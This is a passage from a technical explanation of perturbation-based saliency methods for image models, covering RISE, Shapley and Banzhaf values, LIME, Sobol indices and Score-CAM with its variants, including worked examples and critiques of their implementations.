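The first term is the average score over all masks. An irrelevant pixel has zero covariance, so its RISE score equals that average. In the four-cell example, the average is 0.4, and the covariances are 0.15 for the muzzle (A), 0.05 for each ear (B and C) and 0 for the lawn (D). Dividing the covariances by 0.5 and adding 0.4 gives the RISE scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Since the average and $p$ are the same for every pixel, RISE scores and covariances rank the pixels in the same order. The formula also holds for the graded masks that interpolation produces, because the derivation uses only the average of $M(u)$.

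A pixel with a below-average score is evidence against the class, because showing it lowers the class score, but on an ordinary heatmap it just looks unimportant. Subtracting the average class score from each run's score before adding up the masks gives such pixels negative values, without extra runs. It also removes the noise from some pixels being visible more often than others by chance.

The sign matters most when the question is why two things don't match. A face verification model converts two photographs into lists of numbers, measures the similarity of the lists, and accepts the pair as one person if the similarity passes a threshold. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, wanted maps that would also show which regions made a rejected pair look different. Their method, CorrRISE, masks one photograph, leaves the other whole, and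 records the similarity. By default it uses 500 masks, each with ten squares 30 pixels wide, on faces 112 pixels wide. It then computes the Pearson correlation between each pixel's mask values and the similarity scores:

$$r(u) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, M(u))}{\sigma_F\, \sigma_{M(u)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. A positive value marks a region that resembles the other face, and a negative value marks one that differs. CorrRISE then masks the second photograph and leaves the first unmasked. It never masks both at once, because the model may match two different people when both faces are masked.

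Dividing by $\sigma_{M(u)}$ is useful here because squares in random positions tend to cover the middle of a picture more often than its edges. But dividing by $\sigma_F$ removes the size of the effect, so a similarity that varied by 0.01 could produce the same map as one that varied by 0.5. When Lu and colleagues replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, the maps became meaningless, so the maps depend on what the model has learned. That is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that the maps are accurate. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) extends CorrRISE to identifying a face among several candidates. It reports that RISE tends to mark broad areas as important, but acknowledges that looking at maps is a poor way to decide which method is more accurate.

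### Banzhaf and Shapley values

RISE averages the runs in which a pixel is visible. Another natural measure subtracts the average of the runs in which it is hidden. For masks whose values are all 0 or 1, the hidden runs average $\mathbb{E}[F] - \mathrm{Cov}(F, M(u))/(1-p)$, so the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid M(u)=1] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid M(u)=0] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, M(u))}{p(1-p)}$$

If the cells are independent and $p = 0.5$, this is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. A cell's Banzhaf value is the rise in the target score when that cell is revealed, averaged equally over every combination of visible and hidden states of the other cells. Revealing the muzzle adds 0.8 whenever at least one ear is visible, which is true of six of the eight combinations of the other cells, so its value is 0.6. Revealing an ear adds 0.8 only when the muzzle is visible and the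 other ear is hidden. This is true of two of the eight combinations, so each ear's value is 0.2.

The Shapley value averages the same contributions differently. It starts with everything hidden, reveals the cells one at a time in random order, and averages how much the score rises when each cell appears. The muzzle raises the score unless it appears before both ears, so it contributes in two thirds of the orders and gets about 0.53. The left ear raises the score only if it appears after the muzzle and before the right ear, which happens in one sixth of the orders, so it gets about 0.13.

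| Cell | RISE score | Visible minus hidden (Banzhaf) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (muzzle) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| B (ear) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| C (ear) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| D (lawn) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

*Explaining by Removing* points out that RISE is close to the Banzhaf value but ignores the runs in which the feature is hidden. With exact averages, this omission doesn't change the ranking, because the average output with the feature visible and the overall average together determine the average with it hidden. It does shift the zero point, so an irrelevant cell scores the overall average instead of zero.

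The Shapley values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score for the whole image (0.9) and the score with everything hidden (0.1). Game theorists call this property efficiency. The Banzhaf values add up to 1.0, so they don't divide that difference among the cells, but they are consistent under merging. If the two ears became one cell, its Banzhaf value would be 0.4, the sum of the two old values, whereas its Shapley value would rise from a combined 0.27 to 0.4. This consistency seems to favour Banzhaf values for photographs, where the grid is arbitrary, although merging the ears also changes the muzzle's value under both schemes. *Explaining by Removing* treats the choice as dependent on the use, but judges the Shapley value the most complete summary overall.

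If each cell is shown independently with probability $p$, the visible-minus-hidden difference approaches occlusion's result as $p$ nears 1, and the effect of showing one cell alone as $p$ nears 0. Averaging the difference over every $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. RISE with $p = 0.5$ uses only images that are about half hidden.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

Two other popular methods also run a model on randomly masked inputs, but they get their importance scores by regression. They look for the weighted sum of visible parts that best predicts the model's output. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default procedure of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for images:

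1. Divide the image into superpixels, small patches of similar colour.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies, hiding each superpixel with probability 0.5 by filling it with its own average colour.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies with less hidden.
5. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

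Garreau and Mardaoui prove that if every copy has equal weight, and there are enough copies, the coefficient of superpixel $j$ approaches

$$2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid j \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[F]\big)$$

This is twice the amount by which a RISE score for that superpixel would exceed the overall average, and it is again the Banzhaf value. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) give a short proof that an equally weighted regression over all masks returns the Banzhaf values of any model. *Explaining by Removing* credits the result to game theorists writing in 1992, but Liu and colleagues say the older theorem covers only outputs of 0 or 1 that never fall as more features appear. The proof works because any two cells are in the same state in exactly half of all masks, so one cell's state gives no information about the other's and the regression has no overlap between cells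 to correct for.

So equally weighted regression coefficients and RISE's covariances give the same ranking when the parts are independent, all have the same $p$, and the sample is large. LIME's default weights can make the rankings differ slightly. With 100 superpixels, a copy with 40 hidden gets about twice the weight of a copy with 60 hidden. But about 96% of copies have between 40 and 60 hidden, so almost none are close to the original photograph, even though LIME is meant to explain the model's behaviour near it.

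KernelSHAP departs much further from RISE. It uses regression weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A mask that shows $s$ of $d$ cells gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

The weight is infinite when $s$ is 0 or $d$, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on the blank image and the whole one. With 49 cells, the masks that show a single cell have 12.5 times as much total weight as the masks that show 24. KernelSHAP therefore depends heavily on nearly empty and nearly complete images, which RISE at $p = 0.5$ hardly ever draws. The two methods can rank regions differently without either being wrong.

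Regression also has a statistical advantage when the number of runs is limited. Suppose that, by chance, the lawn was visible more often in runs that showed the muzzle. RISE would include part of the muzzle's effect in the lawn's score, while a regression would correct for the coincidence. Liu and colleagues estimated Banzhaf values on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 runs per feature. The median relative squared error was between 0.037 and 0.055 for a method that, like RISE, reuses each run for every feature, and at most 0.0012 for regression. The advantage depends on how close the model's output is to a sum of separate effects, so it may be smaller for photographs. RISE also couldn't use regression to score individual pixels, because 8,000 runs cannot determine 50,176 coefficients. LIME avoids that problem by working with around 100 superpixels.

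A linear formula also misses whatever the parts do jointly. For the four-cell example, the best equally weighted fit is

$$-0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2B + 0.2C$$

where each letter is 1 if the cell is visible. It predicts 0.5 for the muzzle alone, but the model gives 0.1. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this kind of misfit as noise, which together with any randomness in the model limits how much an analyst can learn from each run.

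### Correlation and cause

RISE runs a randomised experiment on one image, in which a random number generator decides what each mask hides and nothing in the picture can influence that choice. A covariance doesn't usually justify a conclusion about causes, since a third factor may drive both quantities, but random masking rules that out. If the cells are masked independently and runs that show a cell score higher on average, then showing the cell raised the score.

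However, this effect is an average over masked copies and need not hold for the original photograph. Showing an ear raises the average score by 0.2, but hiding that ear in the complete picture changes nothing. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with text in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. Their method, like RISE, hides about half the input at random. They used it to rank the words in film reviews for a sentiment classifier, then deleted the top-ranked words and measured the classifier's performance, where a lower score meant a better ranking. For the language model BERT, occlusion of one word at a time scored 0.531, while the better of their two variants scored 0.598. They explain that hiding half the words often removed the critical ones. When they hid only about one word in twenty, their method scored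 0.527.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that reading them as causal requires assumptions about how the data arose. RISE does intervene on the model's input, so the warning applies less to what it measures than to what people may infer from it about the world. For example, a photograph of the same dog without a lawn would show it on another surface, such as sand or carpet. The covariance measures how the model responds to blotted-out grass, which may or may not resemble its response to sand.

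Even on masked images, RISE measures the effect of a neighbourhood rather than a single pixel, because interpolation makes nearby pixels brighten and dim together. When a grid is enlarged as in RISE, the mask values of two pixels in the same row have a correlation of about 0.7 if they are half a cell apart, 0.25 if they are one cell apart, and zero from two cells on. If the score depended only on one pixel, in simple proportion to its mask value, an irrelevant pixel one cell away would still score above the average by a quarter as much as that pixel does. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) gives the intuition behind this, that a pixel close to an important one is often important too. That is reasonable for most photographs, but the smooth halo around an object in a RISE map comes partly from the masks, so it isn't evidence that the model uses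 the object's surroundings.

### What one number per pixel leaves out

Models that combine features in different ways can have identical RISE maps. Suppose an image has two cells, P and Q, each visible with probability 0.5, and consider three models. The first gives a high score only when both cells are visible, the second adds up the cells' separate effects, and the third gives a high score when at least one cell is visible.

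| Model | Neither visible | P only | Q only | Both | RISE score of P and of Q | Drop when P is hidden from the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Adds | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Needs either | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three models average 0.4 over the masks, and P and Q both score 0.5 in each. Subtracting the average or converting the scores to Banzhaf values still gives the same results for all three. Yet removing P would have a different effect in each model. Because RISE averages over masks, it credits both duplicated and combined evidence, but its map doesn't show which is which.

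Fel and colleagues recover part of this information with Sobol indices, which engineers use to find the inputs that most affect a simulation. These indices divide up the variance of the score over random masks. The first-order index of a cell is the share of the variance that the cell accounts for by itself, and the total index adds its share in every interaction with other cells:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid M_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

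Here $M_i$ is the mask value of cell $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ are the mask values of all the other cells. To estimate the total index, Fel and colleagues take a mask, redraw the value of one cell, run the model on both versions and square the difference between the two scores. Their masks are 11 by 11 grids of values between 0 and 1. They draw the masks from a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than random numbers would.

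With independent on/off masks, the first-order index is the square of the correlation between a cell's visibility and the score, so it adds only a scale to the information in RISE's covariances. The total index also reflects how a cell's influence depends on what else is visible. In the four-cell example, the muzzle has a first-order index of 0.6 and a total index of 0.8. For each ear the figures are 0.07 and 0.27, so about three quarters of an ear's influence depends on the other cells. Fel and colleagues show a similar case in a photograph of a lynx, where the tips of the ears matter only if an eye is also visible.

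In the table above, the total index separates the adding model from the other two. P's first-order and total indices are both 0.5 when the effects add, and 0.33 and 0.67 in each of the other models. Squaring removes the sign, so the index cannot distinguish cells that the model needs together from cells that can replace each other. An analyst can distinguish them by running the model on all four combinations, adding the scores for "both" and "neither", and subtracting the scores for "P only" and "Q only". The result is 0.4 for the model that needs both cells, 0 for the one that adds their effects, and −0.4 for the one that needs only one of them.

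Sobol indices also don't show whether a cell raises or lowers the score. Fel and colleagues offer a signed variant that multiplies the total index by the sign of the occlusion result. In three of four tests on photographs that often contain several kinds of object, this variant placed the map's highest point on the right object more often. They suggest that masking some other object can cause the largest changes in the score. But the variant brings back occlusion's weakness, because the occlusion result for each ear is zero and the ears disappear from the map. Using the sign of the covariance instead would avoid this and require no extra runs.

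*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) compares whole distributions of scores, not just their averages. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a statistic that, with suitable settings, is zero only if two quantities are fully independent. For an on/off patch, HSIC measures how far the distribution of scores with the patch visible differs from the distribution with it hidden. Suppose the score is always 0.5 when P is hidden, and either 0.9 or 0.1 when P is visible, depending on Q. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so RISE rates P as irrelevant. HSIC detects P's effect because showing P changes the spread of the scores.

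A patch's own HSIC value can still miss a pure interaction. If the score is 0.9 when exactly one of P and Q is visible and 0.1 otherwise, then knowing whether P is visible says nothing about the score until one also knows about Q. RISE and HSIC both rate each patch as irrelevant, although the total Sobol index of each is 1, the highest possible. Novello and colleagues therefore add a score for pairs:

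$$H_{i \times j} = H_{(i,j)} - H_i - H_j$$

$H_{(i,j)}$ measures how the score depends on the joint state of two patches, and the subtraction removes what each contributes separately. This removal is exact only for particular settings of the statistic, which Novello and colleagues derive for masks with $p = 0.5$. They give a puma's whiskers as an example of a region that may matter only together with others. Scoring every pair produces many more values than a saliency map, since a 7 by 7 grid has 49 cells but 1,176 pairs.

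## How Score-CAM weights the network's own activation maps

RISE draws its masks at random because it has no information about which parts of an image belong together. Score-CAM instead uses the network's activation maps as masks. It runs the model on each masked image and uses the resulting score to weight that activation map in the saliency map. Wang and colleagues proposed these weights as a replacement for Grad-CAM's average gradients. They object to gradient weights because of saturation and what they call false confidence.

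### Saturation and false confidence

A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, and a sigmoid levels off at both ends. Where such a function is flat, its gradient is zero or nearly zero, so a gradient passing back through it can vanish even when the activations feeding into it matter to the output. This happens in the small network where either of the two inputs was enough for the full output. Wang and colleagues say that saturation also makes gradients noisy.

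How much saturation affects Grad-CAM depends on the network. VGG16 has several layers with ReLUs between its last convolutions and its logits, so saturation can occur there. In the kind of network CAM requires, the gradient of a logit with respect to the last activation maps is the same for every image, so it cannot saturate.

False confidence means that a channel with a high weight contributes little to the score. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with three activation maps from one photograph. Grad-CAM gave the maps weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The researchers enlarged each map, kept only the part of the photograph it highlighted, and measured how far the target score rose above the score for a blank input. The map with the highest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the score least. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause may be vanishing gradients or the averaging of gradients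 over the whole map.

The example is weaker than it looks because it compares only the weights. Grad-CAM multiplies each weight by the activations themselves, so a channel with a weight of 0.035 and a peak activation of 1 adds less to the map than a channel with a weight of 0.021 and a peak of 10. A head may also matter a lot in the whole photograph and still score poorly when everything else is hidden, as the muzzle did in the four-cell example. The test does show that a gradient weight can be a poor predictor of the model's response to a region shown alone, which Score-CAM measures directly.

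### The algorithm

Let the chosen layer have $K$ channels with activation maps $A^1$ to $A^K$. Score-CAM then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the whole image and keep the activation maps.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image.
3. Rescale each enlarged map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The result is the mask $H^k$.
4. Multiply the image by each mask, run the model, and record the target score.
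5. Subtract the score of a baseline image from each of these scores, and turn the $K$ differences into weights with a softmax over the channels.
6. Multiply each original activation map by its weight, add them up, and set negative values to zero.

With $U$ for enlargement and $b$ for the baseline image, the formulas are

$$H^k = \frac{U(A^k) - \min U(A^k)}{\max U(A^k) - \min U(A^k)}, \qquad C_k = f(x \odot H^k) - f(b)$$

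$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_j \exp(C_j)}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Wang and colleagues call $C_k$ the channel-wise increase of confidence. They set the baseline to zero after preprocessing, so hidden pixels take on an average colour, as in RISE. The method works with any convolutional layer, but they prefer the last one because feature extraction ends there. In VGG16 this layer has 512 channels, so each explanation map takes 512 masked runs.

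Score-CAM uses graded masks because a binary mask makes sense for testing a single pixel but not a whole region. However, the rescaling in step 3 stretches every map to the same range, so a channel that barely responds to the image gets a mask with as much contrast as one that responds strongly. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2025) set out to correct this in *ScoreCAM++*. They argue that the rescaling can hide the difference between high- and low-priority activations, so they pass the activation maps through a steeper function, the hyperbolic tangent. Step 6 of Score-CAM does take the strength of the response into account, because it uses the original activation maps. With equal weights, a channel whose activations are ten times as strong adds ten times as much to the saliency map.

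If a channel is zero everywhere, its maximum equals its minimum, so step 3 would also divide zero by zero. The Score-CAM code in InterpretDL, a library for explaining models, checks for this and leaves such a map unchanged. An older copy of another library, pytorch-grad-cam, on Hugging Face has no such check, so a single all-zero channel would make every weight undefined after the softmax.

### Why the baseline score cancels

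The subtraction in step 5 has no effect. Writing $s_k$ for the score $f(x \odot H^k)$, the weight is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(s_k - f(b))}{\sum_j \exp(s_j - f(b))} = \frac{e^{-f(b)} \exp(s_k)}{e^{-f(b)} \sum_j \exp(s_j)} = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The comparison with a blank baseline image does not affect the weights, which would be the same whether that image scored 0.001 or 0.5. What fills the hidden pixels still matters, because it appears in every masked image given to the model.

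The softmax also removes the sign of the increase. Suppose the baseline scores 0.2, one channel's region scores 0.7 and another's scores 0.1. The increases are 0.5 and −0.1, so showing the model the second region makes the class less likely than showing it nothing. Used directly as a weight, −0.1 would subtract the second region from the map. The softmax turns the two increases into weights of 0.65 and 0.35, so the second region is added instead.

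Softmax weights are always positive, so Score-CAM adds every channel's map, including those whose regions count against the class. If the maps come from a ReLU layer, they have no negative values, and neither does their weighted sum. Wang and colleagues apply a final ReLU to keep only features with a positive influence on the class, but it has no effect on such a sum.

The baseline does matter in versions without the softmax. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) uses the plain difference from a black image's score as the weight. Before the ReLU, the saliency map is then

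$$\sum_k s_k A^k - f(b) \sum_k A^k$$

A baseline that scores higher subtracts a larger multiple of the summed activation maps, and the ReLU then blanks out more of the picture.

### The scale of the scores

The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = \exp(s_i - s_j)$$

Suppose a layer has 512 channels, and the target score, measured as a probability, is 0.9 for one channel and 0.1 for each of the others. The top channel's weight is only $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times the weight of any other (0.0043 compared with 0.0019). Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no channel's weight can be more than $e$, about 2.7, times another's. The saliency map is therefore close to a plain average of the 512 activation maps.

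When the scores differ only slightly, an approximation makes this average explicit. With $\bar{s}$ for the mean of the scores, and activations that are never negative,

$$L^c \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_k A^k + \frac{1}{K} \sum_k (s_k - \bar{s})\, A^k$$

Only the second term depends on the class being explained. The first, the average activation map, varies from place to place, so it can determine which pixels look most important. RISE scores also contain an average, but it is a single number and doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels.

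Logits have the opposite effect. If the top channel's logit is 15 and all the others are 5, its weight is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times that of any other channel. It has about 98% of the total weight, so the saliency map is nearly a copy of that channel's activation map. Logits also have no fixed scale. Doubling every logit in a network would leave its ranking of the classes unchanged but square the ratio between any two of Score-CAM's weights.

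Other ways of normalising the weights avoid these extremes. ADAPT-CAM, proposed in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), divides each channel's weight by the sum of all the weights. With the probabilities above, this would keep their ratio of 9 to 1 and give the top channel 1.7% of the total.

### Logits or probabilities

The kind of score Score-CAM uses therefore matters a good deal, but the original paper is ambiguous about it. Wang and colleagues define the model's output as a probability distribution, but their algorithm takes the logit of the class. In the text they adopt the "post-softmax" value because the size of the raw scores varies unpredictably from one forward pass to the next. "Post-softmax" could refer to the class's probability, from a softmax over the classes, or to the channel's weight, from a softmax over the channels. Under the second reading, the text and the algorithm agree.

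The Score-CAM paper supports its use of post-softmax values as weights with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The network classifies the photograph as a dog, and the map for the dog is correct with either post-softmax values or pre-softmax logits. The map for the cat marks both animals when the weights are logits, but separates the cat from the dog when they are post-softmax values.

Either meaning of "post-softmax" could produce this result. Suppose there are only two classes and two channels. One channel's mask leaves the dog visible and gives logits of 15 for "dog" and 9 for "cat". The other leaves the cat visible and gives 8 for "dog" and 10 for "cat". The table shows how the map for "cat" would divide its weight between the two channels.

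| Weights in the map for "cat" | Channel showing the dog | Channel showing the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, divided by their sum | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Logits, then a softmax over channels | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Probabilities, divided by their sum | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| Probabilities, then a softmax over channels | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Plain logits hardly separate the cat from the dog because the dog also has fur, ears and four legs, so it gets a fairly high logit for "cat". The probability of "cat" separates them well because it also depends on the logit for "dog", which is even higher for the dog. Putting those probabilities through a softmax over channels loses much of the separation.

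The libraries that implement Score-CAM differ on these points. Wang and colleagues list several on their code page, including torch-cam, pytorch-grad-cam and InterpretDL. Fernandez's torch-cam code, in *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation*, subtracts the score of the unmasked image instead of the baseline's score. This makes no difference, since any constant cancels.

| Version | Target score | Subtracted from it | Weight |
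|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm of Wang and colleagues | Logit | Score of the baseline image | Softmax over channels |
| torch-cam (Fernandez) | Model's output | Score of the whole image | Softmax over channels |
| pytorch-grad-cam (older copy on Hugging Face) | Model's output | Nothing | Softmax over channels |
| InterpretDL | Probability | Nothing | The probability itself |

Research papers also differ in how they describe Score-CAM's weights. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes the weight as the class probability itself, while *FGP* (2024) and *poster optiCAM* (2023) describe a softmax over channels. "Score-CAM" results in two papers may therefore come from maps computed in different ways.

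The "model's output" in the table is usually a logit, but some networks end with a softmax layer and return probabilities. The same library code then produces nearly equal weights, without any warning. In *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally*, the user amirro1 (2024) reported a more extreme case: every weight was 1, although the scores of the masked images varied. The line of code quoted in the report applies a softmax to each run's outputs separately rather than across the channels. This would explain the problem if the model had only one output, as the user's score function suggests, because the softmax of a single number is always 1.

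Such errors are easy to miss. With equal weights, the heatmap is still a sum of activation maps and may well be brightest on the main object, so it can look convincing without containing any information from the masked runs.

### Classes with low scores and repeated objects

Wang and colleagues also show a photograph that VGG16 scored at 49.6% for "bull mastiff" and 0.2% for "tiger cat". Score-CAM located the right animal for each class. They expect this because each channel's weight depends on the network's response for the class being explained.

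Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, found the opposite. On a photograph that the same kind of network scored 97.12% for "dog" and 0.68% for "cat", Grad-CAM separated the two classes better than Score-CAM. They explain that when a class has a low score, masking may hardly change it. If the probability of "cat" stayed below 0.02 in every masked image, a softmax over channels could not give any channel more than about 2% more weight than another, so the map for "cat" would be almost exactly the average activation map.

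But a mask that hides the dog may raise the probability of "cat" from below 1% for the whole photograph to well above 50%, so the result depends heavily on whether some channel isolates the cat. The two photographs could easily differ in this, and the two teams may also have used different versions of the weights.

Score-CAM seems better suited than Grad-CAM to photographs with several objects of the same class. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Grad-CAM marks mainly one object, while Score-CAM marks them all. They reason that each object can produce a high score by itself, so its channels get high weights independently of the others. Removing the objects one at a time would work less well, because the remaining objects duplicate the evidence.

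### What a channel's score measures

In step 4, the masked image passes through the whole network, which recomputes every channel. The score therefore depends on everything the mask leaves visible, not just the pattern that made channel $k$ respond, so a high weight for channel $k$ doesn't show that the model relies on that channel.

If a channel responds to dog collars, its coarse map, once enlarged into a mask, probably reveals part of the dog's face as well as the collar. The class "dog" may then score well because of the face. If two channels respond in exactly the same places, they get the same mask and the same weight, even if the later layers use only one of them. A channel that responds almost everywhere leaves most of the photograph visible and may score well for that reason alone, though its map does little to show where the evidence is.

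The four-cell example, in which a high score requires the muzzle and at least one ear, shows another limit. Suppose the layer has one channel for the muzzle, one for both ears and one for the lawn, each active only in its own cells. Each mask shows one of these features without the others, so all three channels get the low score of 0.1. They therefore get equal weights, and if their activations are equally strong, the saliency map is flat.

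If we add a channel that covers the muzzle and both ears, it scores 0.9, and the map now separates the dog from the lawn. But the map gives the muzzle and the ears equal importance, even though the model always needs the muzzle and needs only one ear. Score-CAM misses this difference because it tests only the combinations of regions that the layer's channels happen to cover.

Overlap between channels also affects the map. If twenty channels respond to a dog's face and two respond to its tail, the sum includes the face twenty times and the tail twice, so the face would look brighter even if every channel had the same weight and peak activation. RISE doesn't have this bias because its grid makes every pixel visible equally often on average. A bright area in a Score-CAM map can therefore mean that showing it raises the score, that many channels respond to it, or that a few respond very strongly.

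### Hiding regions and switching channels off

Several later methods keep the weighted sum of activation maps but change the weights. *Poly-CAM* (2022) adds the reverse of Score-CAM's test. It hides a channel's region, leaves the rest of the image visible, and uses the resulting fall in the class probability as the channel's weight, with negative values set to zero. Another option uses the sum of this fall and Score-CAM's increase as the weight.

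In the four-cell example with channels for the muzzle, the ears and the lawn, hiding either the muzzle or both ears lowers the score by 0.8, and hiding the lawn changes nothing. The reverse test therefore finds what Score-CAM missed. It would fail if each ear had its own channel, because hiding one ear leaves the other visible. Using both tests covers more cases than either alone, but requires a second masked run per channel.

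Ablation-CAM changes the network's activations instead of the image. It sets one activation map to zero, lets the remaining layers run, and measures the fall in the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) gives the weight as

$$w_k^c = \frac{y^c - y_k^c}{y^c}$$

where $y^c$ is the normal score for class $c$ and $y_k^c$ is the score without channel $k$. This tests the channel itself, so two channels that respond in the same places can get different weights. But as Li and colleagues point out, a layer often contains several channels with very similar maps. Switching off one of them may hardly change the score because the others still carry the same feature. This is the problem of duplicated evidence again, now among channels instead of regions.

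### FD-CAM

Li and colleagues therefore switch similar channels together. For each channel $k$, their method FD-CAM measures the cosine similarity between its activation map and every other map in the layer. This compares the pattern of the two maps and ignores their overall strength. The 5% of channels most similar to $k$ form its group, which in a layer of 512 channels means about 26. FD-CAM then runs the model with the group switched off and again with only the group switched on, and averages the two results:

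$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[f(x) - f_{\text{off}}(x)\big] + f_{\text{on}}(x)\Big)$$

Here $f_{\text{off}}(x)$ is the score without the group and $f_{\text{on}}(x)$ is the score with the group alone. Every channel has its own group, so groups can overlap. The fixed 5% size ignores how many similar channels each channel has. A channel with none still gets a full group, while a channel with a hundred near-copies gets a group too small to include most of them, so they stay on when the group is switched off.

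To separate classes better, FD-CAM combines these scores with Grad-CAM's gradient weights $\alpha_k$. It rescales both sets of numbers to run from 0 to 1, which gives $\hat{s}_k$ and $\hat{\alpha}_k$, and sets the final weight to

$$\omega_k = \hat{\alpha}_k \, e^{\hat{s}_k} - 0.5$$

FD-CAM subtracts 0.5, a value Li and colleagues chose by experiment, so that weights can be negative. It can therefore subtract a channel's map, whereas Score-CAM's softmax always adds it. The score's influence depends on the gradient. The channel with the highest gradient gets a weight between 0.5 and about 2.2, depending on its score. The channel with the lowest gradient gets −0.5 whatever its score, even if switching its group changes the output more than switching any other. FD-CAM thus brings back some of the dependence on gradients that Score-CAM was meant to remove.

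Li and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by adding pixels in order of importance and, separately, removing them. On their overall measure, where higher is better, FD-CAM scored 0.4533, Ablation-CAM 0.4489 and Score-CAM 0.4363. Ablation-CAM, which switches off single channels and uses no gradients, therefore achieved most of FD-CAM's improvement over Score-CAM. The test does not show how much each of FD-CAM's own additions contributed to the small remaining gain.

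### Smoothed and integrated versions

Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) found Score-CAM's maps coarse and sometimes noisy. Their method, *SS-CAM*, averages each channel's score over several runs with random noise. One variant adds the noise to the activation map before multiplying it by the image, and the other adds it to the masked image. Both variants change only the channels' weights. The final map is still a weighted sum of the same activation maps, so averaging cannot add detail that those maps lack.

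In Fernandez's version, the noise has a default standard deviation of 2, although the mask it is added to runs only from 0 to 1. About four in five of the resulting values fall outside that range, so many pixels are inverted or greatly amplified instead of dimmed.

SS-CAM's reported gains over Score-CAM are small and mixed. Average drop measures how much of the class score is lost when the model is given only what the map highlights. On VGG16, it was 90.07% for Score-CAM and 89.01% and 90.17% for the two variants of SS-CAM. Ten people without training in the field also chose among the maps for 250 photographs. They preferred the variant with noise in the masked image in 20.60% of responses and Score-CAM in 14.92%. These preferences are evidence about how the maps look but not about their faithfulness.

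Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *IS-CAM*, replace the noise with a gradual increase in the mask's strength. They adapt the idea of averaging gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and average the channel's score over $N$ steps as the masked image builds up from zero. They describe the steps as covering the range from 0 to 1, but their formula adds each step to the total of the previous ones:

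$$M_{i+1} = M_i + \frac{i}{N}\,(x \odot A^k), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

With $N = 10$, the multiplier passes 1 halfway through and ends at 4.5. Fernandez's code, which starts one step later in the series, ends at 5.5. About half of the runs therefore use images with exaggerated contrast, which lie beyond the end of the path to the original image.

In Naidu and colleagues' own comparison on VGG16, IS-CAM and Score-CAM performed almost identically. When pixels were added in order of importance, the area under the score curve was 48.13% for IS-CAM and 48.22% for Score-CAM. When pixels were removed, it was 9.92% for both. IS-CAM had a lower average drop, 63.30% against 66.03%, but that difference is hard to interpret because the SS-CAM paper, which also used VGG16 and 2,000 random ImageNet photographs, reported 90.07% for Score-CAM.

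## How RISE and Score-CAM differ and which models each can explain

RISE and Score-CAM both run the model on masked copies of an image and compute a weighted sum, but they differ in the masks they use and in what they sum.

| | RISE | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | Also the activation maps of one layer, but no gradients |
| Source of the masks | Random grids | The image's own activation maps |
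| What fixes their number | The user's choice, often 4,000 or 8,000 | The layer's number of channels, 512 in VGG16 |
| Randomness | A different map for each set of masks | None |
| How scores become weights | Used as they are | Softmax over the channels |
| What the method sums | The masks | The original activation maps |
| Resolution | Cells about 32 pixels wide, shifted at random | Cells 16 pixels wide in VGG16's last convolutional layer |

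### Which regions the masks can test

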